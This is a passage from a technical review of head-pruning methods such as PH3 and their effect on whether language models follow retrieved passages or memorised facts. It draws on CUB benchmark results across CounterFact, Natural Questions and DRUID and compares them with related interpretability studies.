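- Fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, false and empty contexts.
- Prompting, with the best of about 12 prompts for each dataset and model.
- A "multi-agent" procedure, in which the model first judges whether the context is relevant. If it isn't, the model answers without it. Otherwise the model answers from the context, then checks and if necessary revises its answer.
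- COIECD, which compares the output probabilities with and without the context and is designed for conflicts.
- ACD, which makes a similar comparison but is designed for irrelevant text.

The 11 models were GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, six versions of Qwen2.5 (base and instruction-tuned, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. The team ran PH3 on six of them, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

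Each dataset has gold, conflicting and irrelevant contexts. In CounterFact, these are a true sentence, the same sentence with a false answer, and a sentence about something else. In Natural Questions, the gold context is the original Wikipedia passage, and the conflicting context is the same passage with the true answer replaced by a false one, usually generated by a language model. The irrelevant context is another passage from the same Wikipedia page.

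DRUID needed no invented text. Evidence counts as gold if it agrees with the fact-checkers' verdict, and as conflicting if it is relevant but does not agree. About 84% of the conflicting evidence is insufficient to settle the claim, so the expected answer in those cases is "None". Most of the conflicting items therefore test whether a model recognises insufficient evidence, not whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory.

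The main score is 1 or 0 for each item. With a gold or conflicting context, a model scores 1 if its first token is the one the context supports. With an irrelevant context, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did with no context. For example, Qwen2.5 7B completes "The White Stripes originated in" with "Detroit" when it has no context. If the context says that the band originated in Bristol, the model scores 1 for starting to write "Bristol". If the context says only that a Japanese comic was created in Denmark, it scores 1 for "Detroit". Qwen instead answered "Michigan" with that context, which scored 0 even though Detroit is in Michigan, because the score for irrelevant contexts measures whether the answer stays the same rather than whether it is correct.

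### What pruning changed

The table gives the average scores, as percentages, before and after pruning with PH3 to favour the context.

| Model | CounterFact, conflicting | Natural Questions, conflicting | DRUID, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 → 99.4 | 37.6 → 36.4 | 7.3 → 11.6 | 81.0 → 44.8 | 13.7 → 14.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 → 89.7 | 43.9 → 46.3 | 9.4 → 8.7 | 91.5 → 62.4 | 16.2 → 14.6 |
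| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 → 99.0 | 41.1 → 40.9 | 11.6 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 62.5 | 22.4 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 31.7 → 42.5 | 62.8 → 59.9 | 70.3 → 64.7 | 86.2 → 59.8 | 28.2 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 96.3 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 50.1 | 79.0 → 16.7 | 25.3 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 25.9 → 84.0 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 54.7 | 84.5 → 54.1 | 31.0 → 26.9 |

On conflicting CounterFact prompts, pruning raised the score by 35 points on average. Only three of the six models scored above 90%, although the paper describes the results as close to perfect for every model. On Natural Questions, the average fell by just under one point, and only Pythia improved. On DRUID, the two base Qwen models made large gains, while the other models' scores changed by less than six points.

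Pruning also made the models much worse at ignoring irrelevant CounterFact sentences, lowering their scores by 34 points on average. Scores on Natural Questions fell by only about one point, but they were already very low. The table leaves out DRUID's irrelevant contexts because the test set contains only 17 of them.

The two large gains on conflicting evidence in DRUID are less impressive because both models got worse on gold evidence. Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on gold evidence fell from 84.7% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 91.8% to 83.4%. A model that simply answered "None" more often would show the same pattern, because gold evidence always calls for "True" or "False", while conflicting evidence usually calls for "None".

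PH3's memory setting is a more extreme example. It should make a model rely less on its evidence, but in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B it raised the conflicting score from 57.1% to 81.4% and cut the gold score from 87.8% to 3.1%. These scores are close to what a model would get by answering "None" to everything.

### Which heads the team pruned

According to an appendix, CUB searched for memory heads and context heads separately in each model, but always on CounterFact facts that the model recalled correctly. It did not repeat the search on Natural Questions or DRUID. It used 198 validation items from each dataset only to choose how many heads to prune and whether to prune memory heads, context heads or both. CUB therefore tests whether heads found on one-sentence prompts transfer to longer passages, and pruning them hardly helped on Natural Questions.

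A second problem, shown by the settings that the team chose, is that the labels from short prompts were a poor guide to what pruning would do on the other datasets. To favour the context on CounterFact, the best setting pruned memory heads in five models and both memory and context heads in GPT-2 XL. To favour the context on Natural Questions, it pruned heads from the context list in three of the six models, and on DRUID it did so in four. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 29 points on DRUID from pruning ten heads labelled as context heads, which should have made the model use its evidence less. Chance may have played a part, since the validation data had only 66 items for each type of context.

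CUB did not repeat the search for heads on the longer passages, which would have been an important control. Without it, the results could mean that different heads matter on Natural Questions, or that pruning any small set of heads there does little. Kahardipraja and colleagues partly fill this gap. They located heads on NQ-Swap passages and still found that pruning parametric heads changed answers much less than pruning in-context heads. If that holds more widely, pruning memory heads is a weak way to make a model follow a passage, even when the heads were located on the same kind of passage.

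*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also starts from real question answering. It identifies a small set of heads that indicate which part of the context an answer came from, and uses that signal to steer the model towards the context. The method does not rely on short prompts, but it adds information to the model instead of removing heads.

### Prompts, room for improvement and other explanations

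The gains on CounterFact may partly reflect a poor prompt. For CounterFact, Hagström and colleagues followed earlier work in CUB and gave most models only the context and the sentence to complete, while their prompts for Natural Questions and DRUID included instructions and two worked examples. With a better prompt and no pruning, the five models that had started below 60% on conflicting CounterFact items all scored at least 94%. They ask whether some methods help only when the prompt is inadequate.

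Limited room for improvement explains some of the failures on Natural Questions. In five of the six models, even the best method tested raised the conflicting score by less than six points. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose score rose from 41.1% to 61.9% with fine-tuning and to 57.5% with a better prompt. PH3 left it at 40.9%, even though a large gain was possible. In the tests by Li and colleagues, PH3 did better on NQ-Swap, where the unmodified models generally followed the passage less often and so had more room to improve.

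Task format is a weaker explanation. In CounterFact, the model completes a sentence, whereas in DRUID it judges a claim. In the DRUID study, Hagström and colleagues rewrote CounterFact as a claim-checking task and repeated a head-pruning experiment in Pythia. Pruning had much the same effect in both formats. The evidence was still a single artificial sentence, so this result suggests that the kind of text matters more than the task format.

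PH3 may also have been less precise in the Qwen models than in the older ones. Qwen2.5 has 12 heads per layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28 in the 7-billion one, but the heads that the team lists for pruning are numbered only 0 and 1 in the smaller model and 0 to 3 in the larger. Heads in these models share keys and values within groups, and each layer has two groups in the smaller model and four in the larger. Each pruned "head" may therefore have been a group of six or seven heads, which could include heads with opposite effects. If so, the setting that led the instruction-tuned 7B model to answer "None" so often removed more than a quarter of its attention heads.

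Long inputs cannot be the cause of the transfer problem, because CUB has none. Each question comes with one document, and the average context is 46 characters in CounterFact, 1,810 in Natural Questions and 700 in DRUID. Within Natural Questions, scores were slightly lower for longer contexts, with a correlation of about −0.2. The team deliberately left out contexts of more than 4,000 tokens and prompts with several documents. The problem thus appears even with a single passage of ordinary length, when the model does not have to find the right passage among many. The main contrary result is still the five-passage experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which pruning improved answers in three older models.

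### Following relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones

A RAG system has no advance information about whether a retrieved passage will be useful. In CUB, methods that helped a model follow relevant passages tended to make it worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and vice versa. On Natural Questions, the scores of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B show gains in ignoring irrelevant passages alongside losses in following relevant ones.

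| Method | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| PH3, favouring context | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| PH3, favouring memory | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| Prompting | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Multi-agent | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |

The methods that helped most with irrelevant passages all lowered the score on conflicting ones. The gains and losses on Natural Questions and DRUID nearly cancelled out when averaged over models and all context types.

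Pruning is especially prone to this problem because it removes the same heads whatever the passage contains. Removing a head that supports the memorised answer helps when the retrieved passage corrects an outdated fact, but hurts when the passage is useless. Asked about the French president's residence, a model without such a head might follow a correct news report more reliably, but it might also wrongly answer "Versailles" after reading the irrelevant visitor's guide.

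Irrelevant text can displace a memorised answer even without pruning. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which adding a context to the prompt, relevant or not, led models to abandon a previously correct answer in over 60% of cases. But CUB may slightly exaggerate the difficulty. For 14% of its supposedly irrelevant Natural Questions passages, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage, so some of those passages probably contained it.

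One response is to filter the text before the model answers. The multi-agent procedure does this, as does the system in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* for single statements. The filter needs to recognise a relevant passage even when the passage contradicts the model's memory. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B correctly identified nearly all irrelevant CounterFact sentences, but it also rejected 89% of the conflicting ones as irrelevant. The models often reasoned that a statement was irrelevant because it was false, although they were instructed not to judge its accuracy. On Natural Questions, where the passages are longer, the same Qwen model accepted 76% of the conflicting contexts.

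### Longer inputs and other models

Pruning a single head can have a fairly stable effect as a text grows, at least when nothing contradicts the model's memory. *SEAL* (2025) tests LongChat-7B, a model adapted to 32,000 tokens, on finding a number of up to five digits in a long text. Pruning one head at a time raised or lowered accuracy by about 20% or more, and heads that helped or hurt at medium lengths did the same at long ones. Both lengths use the same artificial task, so this is better evidence about length than about the move from templates to retrieved text.

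*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) disabled up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This made the models' answers less faithful to the passages, while disabling other heads had no significant effect. The result extends the evidence on retrieval heads to larger models and answers of several sentences, but it does not show that any head intervention improves an answer.

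Reweighting heads during generation has produced modest improvements. *COMPASS* (Sahay and Pandya, 2025) monitors how much each head uses the context and adjusts heads that use it too little as the model writes. This reduced hallucinations by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points on tests that include RAGTruth and HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. The method adapts to each prompt, whereas PH3 applies one fixed list of heads. But hallucinations can occur without a knowledge conflict, so the result is only indirect evidence about memory heads.

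Heads found in a base model seem to remain important after instruction tuning. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The Jaccard overlap between the most important heads in each pair was 0.60 to 0.82. In the base models, suppressing the top five context heads reduced the share of answers that followed a false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads changed little. Suppressing the context heads had less effect after tuning, partly because the tuned models followed one-sentence falsehoods only 22% to 37% of the time even without suppression.

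Suppressing five memory heads raised the share by only 4 to 25 points. PH3 relies mainly on this weaker operation to make a model follow its documents. Pandere and colleagues' results support transfer from base models to tuned ones, but they do not extend to retrieved passages because the prompts were derived from ParaConflict and had one-token answers.

No published study appears to have tested memory-head pruning in a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. CUB excluded reasoning models to keep all its methods compatible. These models would be a demanding test because, after the first few steps, the context also includes the model's own earlier text, and a head that copies from a passage may copy from that text too.

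### Damage to other abilities

Pruning heads to make a model rely on memory can make it worse at using a passage, even when the passage doesn't conflict with its memory. On gold passages from Natural Questions, PH3's memory setting lowered the score of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 44.0% to 19.4%, and that of its instruction-tuned version from 70.1% to 48.8%. These questions are often too obscure for a small model to answer from memory, so it needs the passage.

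The factual consistency of summaries also fell steadily as Gema and colleagues disabled more retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B (a correlation of −0.93). Disabling random heads reduced it too, though the results varied widely from one random set to another.

Other heads seem to link a model's reasoning to its final answer. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports disabling 25 heads that help a model move from its internal reasoning to German. In one case, the model correctly calculated −9 but could not find the matching multiple-choice option. Disabling the top 25 retrieval heads for German did not cause such failures. These are individual examples, but a benchmark with one-word answers would probably miss this kind of damage.

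Researchers can choose heads in a way that limits these side effects. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) prunes heads in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models to stop them reciting training text word for word. Random pruning raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 147. Choosing heads by their effect on that text reduced recitation while keeping perplexity the same or improving it. PH3 has no comparable safeguard. Pruning different sets of heads could reduce recitation, which suggests that this kind of memory is spread across many heads. The same may not be true of the memory used to recall facts.

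Perplexity alone is not a sufficient check, because a model with lower perplexity can still do worse on a specific task. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares ways of removing 30% of a model's heads or neurons. Removing random heads raised perplexity on simple stories from 11.5 to 140, while removing the neurons with the smallest weights raised it only to 75. But the model with neurons removed did worse on a test of completing a sentence with the right name. Its logit for the right name was 2.5 below its logit for the wrong name, compared with 0.7 below when random heads were removed.
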